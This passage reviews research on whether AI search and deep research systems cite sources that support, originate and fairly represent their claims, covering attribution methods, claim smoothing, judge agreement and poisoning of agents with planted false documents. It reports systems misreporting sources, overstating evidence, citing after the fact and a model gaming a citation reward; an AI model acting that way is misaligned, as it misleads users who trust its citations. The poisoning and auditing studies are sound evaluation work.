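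The other two papers studied AI Overviews, the summaries that Google places above its search results. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, ran 55,393 trending searches in March and April 2026 and split the resulting overviews into 98,020 claims. Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, used 3,611 health questions in September.

| Audit | Systems | What had to support the claim | Share without support |
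|---|---|---|---|
| Onweller and colleagues | 11 commercial models writing reports | The page it cites | 23% to 61%, depending on the model |
| Seo and colleagues | Ten models with web search | The page it cites | 30.6% |
| Xu and colleagues | AI Overviews, trending searches | Any page the overview cites | 11.0% |
| Agnoli and colleagues | AI Overviews, health questions | A page it cites | About 43% |

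The two studies of AI Overviews differ by a factor of four in their rates of unsupported claims, and the gap widens if we compare only health, where Xu and colleagues found that about 5% of claims lacked support. The results differ partly because that study accepted a claim if any page cited anywhere in the overview backed it, even in vaguer terms, and an overview cites about eight pages. Agnoli and colleagues required support from a page attached to that particular statement. They also used longer questions, averaging 44 words, and a different program to judge support.

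In the familiar figure of one unsupported claim in nine, a claim therefore counts as supported if anything the overview cites backs it. A stricter test, whether the source cited for a claim supports that claim, is more useful for locating errors. A reader who follows a link and finds no support doesn't know that the evidence is on one of seven other pages, and has to do more work to find it.

Of the 11.0%, 7.0 percentage points were claims that no cited page mentioned, 2.7 were claims that a cited page contradicted, and 1.4 were claims on which the cited pages conflicted. Even this generous figure is uncertain. Xu and colleagues did not read pages on social media and video sites. If those pages supported every doubtful claim in the overviews that cited them, the rate would fall to about 5.3%. Their program also failed to extract about 17% of the facts in a sample of overviews, and nobody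 checked those facts.

Agnoli and colleagues found that another 20.8% of all statements in the health overviews were factual claims with no citation, which a support rate for cited claims leaves out. Overviews without any citations were more common for high-risk questions, such as those about possible emergencies (17.6%), than for low-risk ones (6.4%).

In the research reports that Onweller and colleagues audited, every link from GPT-5.4 worked and 93.7% led to a page on the right topic, but only 47.7% of its citations supported their claims. The true rate of support may be somewhat higher, because when a citation came at the end of a passage, the audit program applied it to all the uncited sentences before it, including some it may not have been intended to cover.

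More searching made cited sources less likely to support the claims attached to them. Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on two models' use of search tools from 2 calls to 150. Support fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6, although more than 92% of links still worked and led to relevant pages. The researchers suggest that models confuse facts from different pages when they have more to merge. Longer reports might also explain part of the drop.

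### Fit sources and faithful use

Of these researchers, only Seo and colleagues score the third and fourth tests together. They rate a source's fitness from 1 to 5, using a table that crosses ten subject areas with six kinds of publication. A personal blog might be suitable for a question about cooking but not for one about medicine. On this scale, 27.1% of citations scored 2 or less.

Models that did well at choosing suitable sources often did badly at reporting them accurately, and vice versa. GPT-5 chose unsuitable sources for 8.0% of its citations but misreported the source in 42.3%. Claude Haiku misreported the source in 12.3% but chose unsuitable sources for 30.1%. The company that supplied the model accounted for 96% of the variation in suitability, and Seo and colleagues attribute this mainly to the company's search system. Two Perplexity models fit this explanation. Their suitability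 rates differed by less than two percentage points, although the one that reasons before answering misreported 18.0% of its sources and the other misreported 34.1%.

About a fifth of all citations failed only on suitability, so a checker who tested support alone would have approved them. In one case, all ten models reached the same conclusion about vitamin A in fish oil, so a reader could not have told from the conclusion which answer to trust. Anthropic's models cited the US National Institutes of Health and reported it faithfully. Perplexity's and Google's models cited marketing blogs, and 80% to 100% of their citations lacked support.

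Type of publication is still only a rough measure of how well a source suits a claim. A published trial like source A would score well in the table whether or not it had a control group. To catch the weakness that D describes, a checker would have to compare the study's design with the kind of claim it is cited for.

An answer with many citations is likely to contain at least one flawed one. Depending on the model, between 71.3% and 96.1% of responses had at least one citation that failed on support, suitability or purpose (such as an advertisement cited for a factual question). The paper calls this the share of users affected, but it is a share of responses. For Claude Sonnet, 13.1% of citations misreported their source, and responses averaged 12.7 citations. If failures were independent and every response had that many citations, about 83% of responses would contain at least one misreported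 source. The actual figure was 62.9%, partly because some responses have many more citations than others, and perhaps because failures cluster.

Better support doesn't necessarily mean a more accurate answer. Agnoli and colleagues graded the health overviews against criteria written by physicians and found no relationship between accuracy and the share of supported statements. A model can state something true and cite the wrong page. Support is still worth measuring because it lets a reader check a claim, but a high score doesn't replace that check.

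### What a verbatim quotation guarantees

A citation to a long page leaves the reader to find the relevant passage. One remedy is to make the model quote that passage word for word. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Verifiable by Construction*. They required 14 models to answer 222 clinical questions from four guidelines on heart disease and diabetes, and to support each claim with its own quotation.

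The researchers then checked every sentence that made a clinical claim in three stages:

1. A program checked whether the sentence had a citation.
2. The program checked whether the quoted words appeared in the cited section, allowing for small differences in formatting and for marked omissions.
3. An LLM judge, meaning a language model that grades text, saw only the question, the claim and the quotation, and decided whether the quotation supported every part of the claim.

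Most models passed the first two stages easily, but many of their claims failed the third. Claude Opus 5 gave verbatim quotations for 98.0% of its claims, but the quotations fully supported only 37.1%. GPT-5-mini, the best model by this measure, gave verbatim quotations for 99.1% and full support for 78.3%. Quotations that gave no support at all were rare. When a claim failed, it usually included a detail that the quotation did not. One model advised low-dose aspirin from the twelfth week of pregnancy, but its quotation covered only the aspirin and the dose, not when to start. Less often, the claim made the guideline's recommendation stronger or applied it to more patients.

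Much of the missing evidence was in the sections the model had read. When a language model searched those sections for the missing evidence, the share of Claude Opus 5's claims with full support rose to 85.1%. The main fault was therefore in choosing what to quote. Telling the models to quote support for every part of a claim helped most of them but did not close the gap.

A verified quotation guarantees that the words exist in the source, but not that they support the whole claim or mean the same thing in context. Suppose the four-day-week answer had included the claim "A survey found that productivity rose" and cited B's headline, "Four-day week lifts productivity, survey finds", as an exact quotation. A judge who saw only those words would probably approve the claim, although the word "self-rated" appears three paragraphs later. Zhang and colleagues also point out that a guideline can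 be out of date, so a claim it fully supports may be wrong.

Even so, quotations make errors much easier to locate. The reader compares one sentence with another instead of searching a whole page. When a quotation is incomplete, the reader can see which words still need checking, such as the starting date in the aspirin example. The test was close to a best case, though, because the researchers wrote questions that the guidelines could answer. Open web research would probably produce more claims that no good quotation supports.

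### How far automatic judges agree with people

Nearly all these figures depend on a language model's judgement of support. Researchers usually test such a judge by having people label a sample and computing Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed rate of agreement and p_e is the rate expected by chance. The judge from Agnoli and colleagues agreed with people on 81 of 100 statements. They would have agreed on about 51 by chance, so κ is 0.61.

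| Study | Judge | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | TRUE, a 2022 language-inference model | κ of 0.70 for recall, 0.53 for precision |
| Narayanan Venkit and colleagues | GPT-5 | Correlation of 0.62 |
| Agnoli and colleagues | HallOumi, a small open model | κ of 0.61 |
| Seo and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini | κ of 0.79 to 0.88 across five kinds of judgement |
| Zhang and colleagues | DeepSeek V4 Flash | κ of 0.86 and 0.81 with two people |
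| Xu and colleagues | Grok 4.1 Fast | Same label on 98 of 100 claims |

The better results are close to the level of agreement between people. Zhang and colleagues' two annotators agreed at a κ of 0.85. People and models both do well when they check a claim against a short passage. This is much easier than judging claims against a whole research literature, which Huang and colleagues' specialists failed at.

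The choice of judge still affects the results. Zhang and colleagues compared their main judge with two others and found agreement of κ = 0.79 with GPT-5-mini and κ = 0.65 with Grok 4.3. A difference of a few percentage points between audits that used different judges therefore means little.

The direction of a judge's mistakes matters too. In 16 of the 19 disagreements in Agnoli and colleagues' sample, people found support where the judge had found none. The researchers used this to raise their estimate of the share of cited statements that were supported to 56.7%, which is why the table lists 43% as unsupported. This correction makes the overall rate more accurate but doesn't identify which flagged statements were sound, so a reader who relied on the flags would still waste time on false alarms.

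People agreed with all 60 of the failure verdicts they reviewed from Xu and colleagues' judge, which is the most encouraging result for a reader who wants to find errors. With a sample of that size, up to about 5% of the judge's failure verdicts could still be false alarms.

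## Whether the cited source is where the claim came from

Source A supports claim 1 in the four-day-week answer because it reports that burnout fell. But the model may have written "Burnout fell" from memory and then cited A because A reports the same thing. A claim's origin is the text that caused the model to write it. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, call the search for origins contributive attribution and the search for support corroborative attribution.

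Claim 2 probably came from source B, even though source B doesn't support it. The opposite case, where a source supports a claim but the model didn't use it, is harder to notice. If a model writes that Berlin is the capital of Germany and cites a page that supports this, the answer looks the same whether or not the model used the page. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call a citation faithful only if the document both supports the statement and helped to cause it. They use "post-rationalization" for answering from memory and then finding a matching document.

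Some systems are designed to write the answer first and add citations afterward, so the citations can't show where the claims came from. Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025), in *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*, compared this approach with citing while writing. They found a trade-off between coverage and correct citation, and found that retrieval quality mattered most in both approaches.

### When the origin matters

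For a reader checking a single claim, the right thing to check first is whether the cited source supports it. A manager who wants to know whether burnout fell can open A and read the result. How the model came to write the sentence doesn't affect whether it is true. Support is also easier to test than origin, because anyone can compare a claim with a page, while testing origin requires running the model again.

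The origin of a claim matters when someone needs to correct the answer. Suppose a correction to A reports that burnout didn't fall. Giving the system the corrected version should change the answer if the claim came from A. But if the system wrote the claim from memory, it may write the same sentence again and cite another page.

A citation found after a claim is written can also make a guess look researched. Suppose 20 studies test a schedule that has no effect on output, and each has a 5% chance of reporting a rise anyway. The chance that at least one reports a rise is 1 - 0.95^20, or about 64%. A system that guesses "output per hour rose" and then looks for a study reporting a rise will often find one, and the citation will pass a test of whether the source supports the claim. Knowing where the claim came from wouldn't fully solve this, since a system could also read all 20 studies first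 and cite only one that reports a rise. The reader would still need to know what the other 19 found.

### Deleting sources to see what changes

ContextCite looks for a claim's origin by deleting parts of the context, meaning the text the model had in front of it when it wrote the answer:

1. Divide the context into sources s₁ to s_d, usually single sentences.
2. Delete a random selection, giving each sentence a one-in-two chance of staying. Record the selection as a list v, with vᵢ = 1 if sentence i stays and 0 if it goes.
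3. Run the model on what remains and record f(v), the probability that it would write the same claim. The question and the earlier part of the answer stay in place.
4. Convert the probability to log odds, g(v) = ln(f(v) / (1 − f(v))), which can take any value and so suit a linear model better.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, for example 32 times.
6. Fit g(v) ≈ b + w₁v₁ + … + w_d v_d, using a method called LASSO that sets most of the weights to zero.

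The weight wᵢ estimates how much sentence i raised or lowered the log odds of the claim.

For claim 2, suppose the context has five sentences: A's result, B's headline ("Four-day week lifts productivity, survey finds"), B's later explanation that staff rated themselves, C's result and D's warning. Four of the runs might give these invented figures:

| Deleted | Probability of "Output per hour rose" | Log odds |
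|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.73 | 1 |
| B's headline | 0.05 | −3 |
| C's result | 0.88 | 2 |
| B's headline and C's result | 0.12 | −2 |

If deleting the other three sentences changes nothing, the weights are about +4 for B's headline, −1 for C's result and 0 for the rest. The claim came from the headline; C's result made it less likely, but not by enough to prevent it, and the explanation that staff rated themselves had no effect. A support test would show only that B doesn't back the claim, while the weights also show which sentence the model relied on and which it ignored.

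In one of Cohen-Wang and colleagues' examples, 32 deletions were enough for a context of 98 sentences, because a typical claim depends on only a few sentences. The method matched or beat simpler ones on three datasets. Llama-3-8B, a small open model, was also more accurate at checking its own answers when given only the highest-weighted sentences than when given the whole context. The method takes about 32 times as much computation as generating the answer, but the same runs can be used for every claim in the answer.

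A weight near zero is harder to interpret. Claim 5, "So the firm can keep its output with fewer hours", follows from claims 2 and 3, which stay in place during the test, so deleting sources may barely affect it. Repeated information causes a similar problem, because if ten pages repeat B's headline, the claim survives unless all ten are deleted together. Random deletion removes all ten once in 1,024 runs on average, so a set of 32 runs has only about a 3% chance of including one where that happens.

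The model may also know the fact already. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, tested this by training three open models on documents that later appeared in their contexts. They compared how ContextCite and three other methods ranked the passages before and after the training. Agreement between the rankings was only 0.34 to 0.56, where 1 is perfect agreement. When they adapted the methods to label each passage as already learned or new, accuracy stayed close to the 50% expected by chance. A near-zero weight can correctly show that deleting a source changed nothing, even if the source is relevant and supports the claim.

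### Using deletion as a training signal

Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, use deletion to teach a model which sentences to cite. Let r be a statement, C the context and E the sentences that r cites. Their reward adds two quantities:

drop = log p(r | C) − log p(r | C without E)

hold = log p(r | E) − log p(r | C)

The drop is large if the model needs the cited sentences to produce the statement. The hold is high if those sentences are enough by themselves. The log p(r | C) terms cancel, which leaves:

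reward = log p(r | E) − log p(r | C without E)

With the invented figures for claim 2, citing B earns a reward of ln(0.88 / 0.05), or about 2.9, and citing A earns ln(0.12 / 0.73), or about −1.8. The reward is therefore higher for citing B, even though B doesn't support the claim. Citing B correctly records where the claim came from and would help a reader find the misreading, but it doesn't correct the sentence.

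Chuang and colleagues first used the reward without training. The model proposed ten sets of citations for each statement, and a program kept the set with the highest reward. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter model to prefer answers with the selected citations over its original answers. Citation F1, which combines recall and precision, rose from 73.8 to 77.9 with training, and to 79.1 when the program also selected among the trained model's citations.

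The citations selected for training were slightly longer than the rejected ones, so the model could learn to make citations longer instead of better. On one dataset, this reduced F1 from 64.1 to 60.5. Adding random nearby sentences to the shorter citations in the rejected answers fixed the problem, and training then raised F1 to 71.5.

The benchmark used GPT-4o to judge how well citations supported the statements they were attached to. The results show that rewarding a model for citing the sources it used can improve this support, but they don't show how often the citations identify where a statement came from. Trinh and colleagues warn that the reward is less reliable for facts the model can state without the source. Deleting the right source barely changes the probability of such a statement, so a good citation receives little reward.

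### Planting words in the wrong document

Wallat and colleagues tested whether adding a few words to a document would make a model cite it. They asked Command R+, a Cohere model trained to give cited answers, to answer questions from five Wikipedia passages. They then took a short phrase that the model had cited, such as "Emperor penguin", added it to a different document and asked the question again. If the model cited the altered document, that would suggest it was matching words.

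When an answer repeated the phrase, the model cited the altered document 12% of the time if that document was a random one, 57% if it was relevant but the model had not cited it before, and 55% if the model had already cited it for something else.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test and added a control it had lacked by measuring how often the model cites the same document without the added words. For documents already cited elsewhere in the answer, the control rate was 100% by construction, so a high rate after the words are added shows very little. This makes Wallat and colleagues' 55% hard to interpret. For relevant but uncited documents, the control rate was zero.

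Their model was the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B. In one answer, it correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about him. The researchers then added four words of that answer to a plot summary of a Batman television episode. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary, although the Ledger article was still available.

Citations moved like this for 14.0%, 9.1% and 14.8% of claims on three Wikipedia datasets, and for 2.9% on a dataset of web pages. These rates are well below 57%, perhaps partly because Khan and Bhuyan allowed only one citation per sentence, so the model had to drop the original source to cite the altered one. Other teams had trained three search agents from the same model by rewarding correct answers, and these agents did no better. The test could have detected a change of about seven percentage points, but it gave the agents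 fixed passages instead of letting them search.

Khan and Bhuyan's test measures how often citations follow words planted in a document. Ordinary documents contain no planted words, so the test doesn't establish their conclusion that roughly one citation in seven is unfaithful on the Wikipedia questions. They also acknowledge that once the words are in the document, a model that cites it may simply be following the instruction to answer from the passages. The safer conclusion is that a few matching words can be enough to change which document a model cites, so a citation is weak evidence of where a claim came from.

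### Finding the agent that made the mistake

Many deep research systems divide the work among several agents. A searcher condenses web pages, a researcher writes notes from the results, and an orchestrator merges the notes into a report. Locating an error in the report then includes finding which agent introduced it.

Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, do this by comparing each agent's output with its own inputs. They distinguish four kinds of mistake:

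- Hallucination: the inputs don't fully support the sentence.
- Uncited input reliance: the sentence depends on input that had no citation.
- Uncited output: the input had citations, but the agent dropped them all.
- Insufficient citations: the agent left out some of the citations that the sentence needs.

The method traces an error back from a sentence in the final report that its citations don't support. If the orchestrator introduced the error, the search stops there. Otherwise, the method finds the notes that support the sentence and tests the agent that wrote them, and repeats this until it finds a mistake or reaches a web page. For example, if a researcher's note said "Productivity up", citing B, and the orchestrator changed this to "Output per hour rose", the orchestrator is to blame. If the note already said "Output per hour rose", the researcher is.

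This method checks whether claims are supported at each handover, so it doesn't prove what caused a sentence. In one case, the orchestrator wrote claims about Japanese consumers that its inputs didn't fully support, yet the page it cited discussed some of the same points. Hirsch and colleagues suggest that the model already had information about the subject. Deletion tests could examine such cases more directly, but they take a lot of compute in long runs. In *Tokengeist* (2026), which traces influence back through conversations with agents, each use of ContextCite takes 64 passes over the conversation.

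Hirsch and colleagues tested three open systems. The results for Nvidia's AI-Q show why an agent's error rate differs from its share of the errors that readers see:

| Agent in AI-Q | Sampled sentences with a mistake | Share of final-report errors |
|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator | 30.9% | 84.7% |
| Researcher | 70.8% | 14.8% |
| Searcher (summaries) | 62.0% | 0.4% |

Many faulty notes never reach the report. The tracing rule also increases the orchestrator's share of the blame, because it stops at the last agent to make a mistake. If a note is false and the orchestrator then drops its citation, the rule assigns all the blame to the orchestrator. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses a different rule for failed tasks, which assigns blame to the earliest step whose correction would have made the run succeed. That rule is better for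 finding where a problem began, but confirming the step requires knowing how the run would have gone after the correction.

About 70% of the AI-Q orchestrator's errors involved citations, and the rest were hallucinations. In TrajectoryKit, which used a small model throughout, 95% of the final report's errors were hallucinations, often a precise statistic attached to a source that didn't contain it. Hirsch and colleagues think the strength of the models explains the difference, but they didn't test the same system with different models.

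An early mistake can also pass through every later agent unchanged. In one AI-Q run, a search tool's summary included the claim that a US Space Force office would share tracking data with other users, but none of the retrieved pages contained that claim. The researcher agent repeated it with links to real articles, and the orchestrator put the claim and those links in the report. Both agents had represented their inputs correctly, so checking only the last handover would have missed the error.

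The tracing is useful but imperfect. On 50 sentences, it matched human judgments of the kind of mistake 76% of the time. It selected the same supporting passages as people in 75% of the relevant cases.

Based on the results, Hirsch and colleagues tested two separate changes to AI-Q on 50 questions. One replaced the researchers' notes with raw extracts from the pages they cited, because only 3.8% of those extracts had a mistake. The other added a sentence telling the orchestrator not to use information without citations.

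| Version of AI-Q | Citation recall | Citation precision |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.5% | 87.6% |
| Raw extracts | 69.7% | 94.1% |
| Added instruction | 69.6% | 91.0% |

Neither change noticeably affected the overall quality score. The gains in recall are uncertain, since the standard errors are between three and four percentage points.

The researchers repeated the tracing only for the added instruction. The orchestrator's share of errors fell from 84.7% to 77.0%, while the researcher agents' share rose from 14.8% to 23.0%. This rise may not mean that the agents' notes got worse. When the orchestrator makes fewer mistakes, the other agents' share rises automatically, and the tracing can also find faults in the notes that the orchestrator's mistakes had hidden.

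## Conclusions stronger than their sources

Every agent in a deep research system can pass its notes on faithfully, and every citation can lead to a page that supports its sentence, while the conclusion still goes further than the evidence. This is smoothing, which Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026), in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, define by three criteria for a claim:

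1. It states a conclusion drawn from several pieces of evidence.
2. Some of that evidence supports at least part of the conclusion.
3. The conclusion as a whole is stronger or broader than the body of evidence warrants.

Claim 3 in the four-day-week answer, "The gain held across sectors", meets all three conditions. It merges A and B, and A gives it some support because burnout fell across 60 firms. But output did not rise at the factory in C, and neither A nor B compares sectors.

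A strict citation check would still reject claim 3, but it would accept "Evidence from a trial and a survey favours the four-day week", citing A and B, because each half of that sentence matches its source when checked separately. The reasons for doubt are in C and D, which the sentence doesn't cite, so a checker who follows its links never sees them. Even a table that compares each statement with every listed source, like the one in DeepTRACE, would show only that D doesn't support the sentence, not that D weakens it.

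### How SmoothScore works

Singha Roy and colleagues' program, SmoothScore, compares each main conclusion with every document that the report cites anywhere:

1. **Extract the conclusions.** A language model selects the report's main conclusions, usually four to eight, and copies each one with its hedges and stated scope.
2. **Collect evidence.** A supporting agent searches each document for findings that back the conclusion. A sceptical agent searches for findings that contradict or limit it. Both return exact quotations.
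3. **Identify aspects.** The program lists the points on which the documents bear on the conclusion, such as "how productivity was measured", and merges duplicates.
4. **Sort the evidence.** Each quotation goes under the aspect it discusses, so opposing findings on the same point end up side by side.
5. **Score the conclusion.** An LLM judge reads the sorted evidence and gives a score from 1 to 5.

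In one example, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna wrote that building images from tokens, as language models build text, "appears more promising" than the rival diffusion method. The supporting agent found that human raters preferred Emu3, a token-based model, to a diffusion model. A citation check could have stopped there, but the sceptical agent found a table in the same paper where Emu3 scored lower than that diffusion model on an automatic test. SmoothScore gave the conclusion a 4.

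The score depends on the smallest change that would make the conclusion faithful to the evidence. In the invented examples below, the answer cites all four sources.

| Score | Repair needed | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | "Burnout fell in a 60-firm trial, though most such trials lack a control group." |
| 2 | Add a caveat | "Burnout fell in a 60-firm trial." |
| 3 | Change an important part, such as scope or cause | "A four-day week reduces burnout." |
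| 4 | Recast as a much narrower or mixed conclusion | "A four-day week makes staff more productive." |
| 5 | Replace | "A four-day week raises output per hour." |

A score of 3 or more counts as material smoothing, and 4 or more as severe. But the program reads only cited documents, so if the answer leaves out D, the sceptical agent never reads D's warning, and "A four-day week reduces burnout" may get a better score than it should.

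### How often systems overstate their evidence

Singha Roy and colleagues tested seven systems on 125 research questions from four datasets and scored about 5,700 conclusions. The ranges below show each system's lowest and highest results across the datasets.

| System | Material smoothing (3 or more) | Severe smoothing (4 or more) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 23% to 32% | 2% to 4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25% to 27% | 1% to 3% |
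| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45% to 54% | 3% to 8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 46% to 60% | 5% to 9% |
| QUEST (open) | 55% to 73% | 12% to 23% |
| DR Tulu (open) | 59% to 68% | 7% to 13% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 85% to 93% | 22% to 35% |

Even in the best case, at least 22% of conclusions needed more than an added caveat. Scores of 5 were rare for most systems, so the usual fault was exaggerating a conclusion that had some support.

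Systems that cited more documents tended to smooth more. On the largest dataset, Gemini used about 39 documents per report and Luna about 9. But among reports from the same system, the number of documents made almost no difference, so asking Gemini to use fewer sources might not reduce smoothing.

Three patterns recurred across systems:

- **Unsupported composition** joins separate findings into a conclusion that nobody tested. One report said that three ways of saving computation would together prevent large models from slowing down. Each had saved computation in some settings, but no source had tested all three at once.
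- **Scope expansion** drops the conditions under which a result held. A report described image models based on self-attention as needing "substantially fewer parameters" and being less prone to overfitting. The sources showed savings in particular comparisons, and also showed that such models often have as many parameters or more, and can overfit when data is scarce.
- **Premature closure** treats an open question as settled. One report said that a training method "fundamentally resolves" the problem of hospitals holding different kinds of data. The method reduces the problem, but performance still falls as the differences grow.

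The wording of the question can encourage these faults. When a user asks "Which approach is more promising?", a system may drop qualifications to name a winner. The same can happen when a manager asks "Should we adopt a four-day week?"

Models also overstate findings when they summarise only one paper. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 summaries from ten models that are now old with the original texts. They looked for changes such as turning a past result ("patients improved") into a general statement ("patients improve") or a recommendation. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times higher in the models' summaries than in human experts' summaries of the same articles. Telling the models to avoid inaccuracies made broad conclusions more likely. *Generics in science communication* (2026)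 suggests that models may draw broad conclusions because they overrate the credibility of general statements that give no quantity.

### How far people agree with the scores

Two of the SmoothScore researchers independently scored 73 conclusions without knowing which system had written them. They gave the same score 58% of the time and were within one point 96% of the time. The judge, GPT-5, gave the same score as the first researcher 56% of the time and was within one point 93% of the time.

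Agreement on which conclusions to flag was weaker. The first researcher gave a score of 3 or higher to only 62% of the conclusions that GPT-5 scored that high. By that researcher's standard, more than a third of the flagged conclusions needed at most a caveat. The two researchers also sometimes disagreed with each other about which conclusions met this threshold (κ = 0.62).

The scores depend heavily on the choice of judge. Gemini 2.5 Pro matched the first researcher exactly on only 27% of conclusions and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 19%, and both scored more harshly. But every judge ranked the three sampled systems in the same order, with Luna best and Gemini Deep Research worst, which makes it less likely that GPT-5 was favouring another OpenAI model. The size of the gap between systems is less certain, since Luna and Gemini Deep Research differed by 1.33 points in GPT-5's scores but by 0.75 in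 the first researcher's.

The ranking of systems is therefore more trustworthy than the exact percentages. Both annotators had also helped develop the method, so a test with outside experts would be more convincing.

### Reading the sources before writing

Singha Roy and colleagues suspected that systems overstate evidence partly because they haven't read it. On the largest dataset, Luna opened 19% of the pages it cited, and for 45 of its 65 reports it opened none of them. It worked mostly from search snippets with a median length of 585 characters.

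Claude Sonnet 5 fetched in full 2% of the pages it cited. But Anthropic's search tool also returns page content in encrypted form, so the researchers couldn't tell how much Sonnet had read that way.

QUEST visited 74% of the pages it cited and still smoothed more than Luna, so opening pages doesn't by itself prevent smoothing. When QUEST visits a page, a separate model reads it and returns only what seems relevant to QUEST's stated goal. If the goal were "find evidence that productivity rises", the extract from source B could easily leave out how the survey measured productivity.

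To test the explanation, the researchers had Luna and Sonnet 5 answer 61 questions again. In some runs, they turned off web search and gave the model the full text of every document its original report had cited. In some runs, they told the model to state the conditions behind each result, report disagreements, avoid combining findings into a stronger claim, and avoid conclusive language that the sources didn't justify. The table gives the share of conclusions with material smoothing.

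| Condition | Luna | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Original web search | 29% | 61% |
| Web search with instructions | 26% | 44% |
| Full documents | 23% | 51% |
| Full documents with instructions | 12% | 25% |

The two changes worked much better together than either did alone. For Luna, instructions cut the rate by about 4 percentage points and documents by 6, but together they cut it by 17. This makes sense, because a model can't report a limitation until it has read about it, and even then may leave it out unless told to include it.

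The instructions name the same faults that SmoothScore penalises, so a model could improve its score by hedging everything. Statements such as "the evidence is mixed" are hard to fault but of little use to a manager. However, the new reports were longer than the originals, and many kept the originals' main conclusions. One original report said that a model's protection of old knowledge should be "soft and probabilistic, not permanently frozen", although its sources showed that freezing can work. The new version, whose score improved from 4 to 1, still recommended protecting old knowledge but listed freezing as one of the options.

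A separate test suggests that the evidence SmoothScore collects can also help models improve their reports. The researchers asked both models to revise their original reports, then graded the revisions against expert-written criteria. With the full documents, Luna's grade rose by 4.1 points and Sonnet's by 9.7. With only SmoothScore's evidence, which was a fifth to a tenth as long, their grades rose by 4.4 and 12.0 points. Revising without new material added about one point or less.

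None of these changes would recover source D if the first search had missed it, because the models received only documents they had already cited.

### Counting documents for and against

A more direct way to expose disagreement is to count it. Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026), in *ConflictScore*, split an answer into small claims and label every document as supporting, contradicting or irrelevant to each one. Let D⁺ be the set of documents that support a claim and D⁻ the set that contradict it. They calculate two scores, and lower is better for both:

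CS-C = the share of claims for which D⁺ and D⁻ each contain at least one document

CS-R = the average, over all claims, of |D⁻| / (|D⁺| + |D⁻|)

In the paper's example, four of six claims have both supporting and contradicting documents, so CS-C is 0.67, and CS-R is 0.38. FActScore would give the same answer a perfect score, because every claim has at least one supporting document.

A and B would count as supporting claim 3, since the method accepts partial support, and C would probably count as contradicting it. The claim is therefore in conflict, with a ratio of 1/3. D, a review that finds no control groups, would probably count as irrelevant because the lack of control groups doesn't mean that the gain failed to hold. ConflictScore is good at finding open contradictions, but SmoothScore is better suited to limitations like D's, as long as the answer cites D.

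The labels were reliable in testing. On 2,293 examples, the program found 90% of conflicts, and 98% of the conflicts it flagged were real. But more than half the examples came from datasets with deliberately altered facts, such as different founding years for a university, and research findings rarely contradict each other so plainly.

Counting small claims can also penalise an honest answer. Liu and colleagues gave three models conflicting sources on 100 contentious topics and asked for short reports. About half the claims were in conflict, and detailed instructions to hedge and attribute barely changed that share. For Qwen3-32B, it rose from 54% to 56%. The researchers suggest that the instructions led models to write "A reports X; B reports Y", which the program split into two one-sided claims. SmoothScore partly avoids this problem by keeping a conclusion together with its qualifications.

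ConflictScore treats all documents as equally trustworthy and independent, which web pages often aren't. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (Zhao, Hao and colleagues, 2026) examined 256 correct answers from Yuanbao, Tencent's search assistant. In 33.2% of them, several cited web addresses traced back to one original source. If nine news sites repeat source B's press release and C disagrees, a count gives nine against one, although the evidence is one survey against one factory. Zhao and colleagues therefore check where sources got their information before checking whether they conflict.

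The documents a system never opened need a different comparison. *Search Shapes Conclusions* (2026) fixes a pool of N documents in advance and gives each a score Yᵢ from −1 to 1 for how strongly it points one way or the other. The conclusion that the whole pool supports is the average:

θ* = (1/N) × Σ Yᵢ

Suppose A scores 1, B scores 0.5, C scores −0.5 and D scores 0. The average is 0.25, but a system that opens only A and B would get 0.75. The documents a system finds first can widen this gap, because they influence what it searches for next and when it stops. The average of all four describes only the chosen pool, not the truth. D also fits the scale badly, because its warning should reduce the weight given to A, but a score of 0 treats it as one more neutral document.

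### When a source is false

In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how false sources affect a report's conclusion. They wrote false documents for 100 research tasks and placed them among the search results of two open research systems, each running on three different models. One document described an invented feature of a chemistry program, with made-up accuracy figures. No report reached the false conclusions without these documents, but 54.7% did when the search results included just one.

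Adding more false documents made little difference, never raising the share of reports that adopted the false conclusion above 61%. Timing mattered much more, with the share rising from 40.5% when the documents arrived at the start of the research to 85.5% when they arrived after the last search, just before the system wrote its report. Documents written like research papers were more persuasive (61.0%) than social media posts (37.5%).

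The models could identify these documents as false when that was their only task. Zhu and colleagues kept a document only if five models with web search had each judged it misleading, and three of those models also ran the research systems. They tested three defences: asking the systems to verify evidence, adding a final check of the report, and doing both. Between 15% and 62% of reports still contained the false conclusion, depending on the model and the defence.

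These systems may have found nothing that contradicted the false document. *DRNOISE* (2026) addresses this possibility by keeping the true evidence in the collection. In one task, the system must identify which supplier had a valid safety certificate and delivered every March shipment on time. It has to combine certificates with delivery records to find the answer, while a false trade review directly names the wrong supplier. Adding one such document to each task cut GPT-5.4's accuracy from 82% to 16%. Among the four models that did well without the false documents, accuracy fell by 66 to 88 percentage points. These models often retrieved true records and still gave the false answer.

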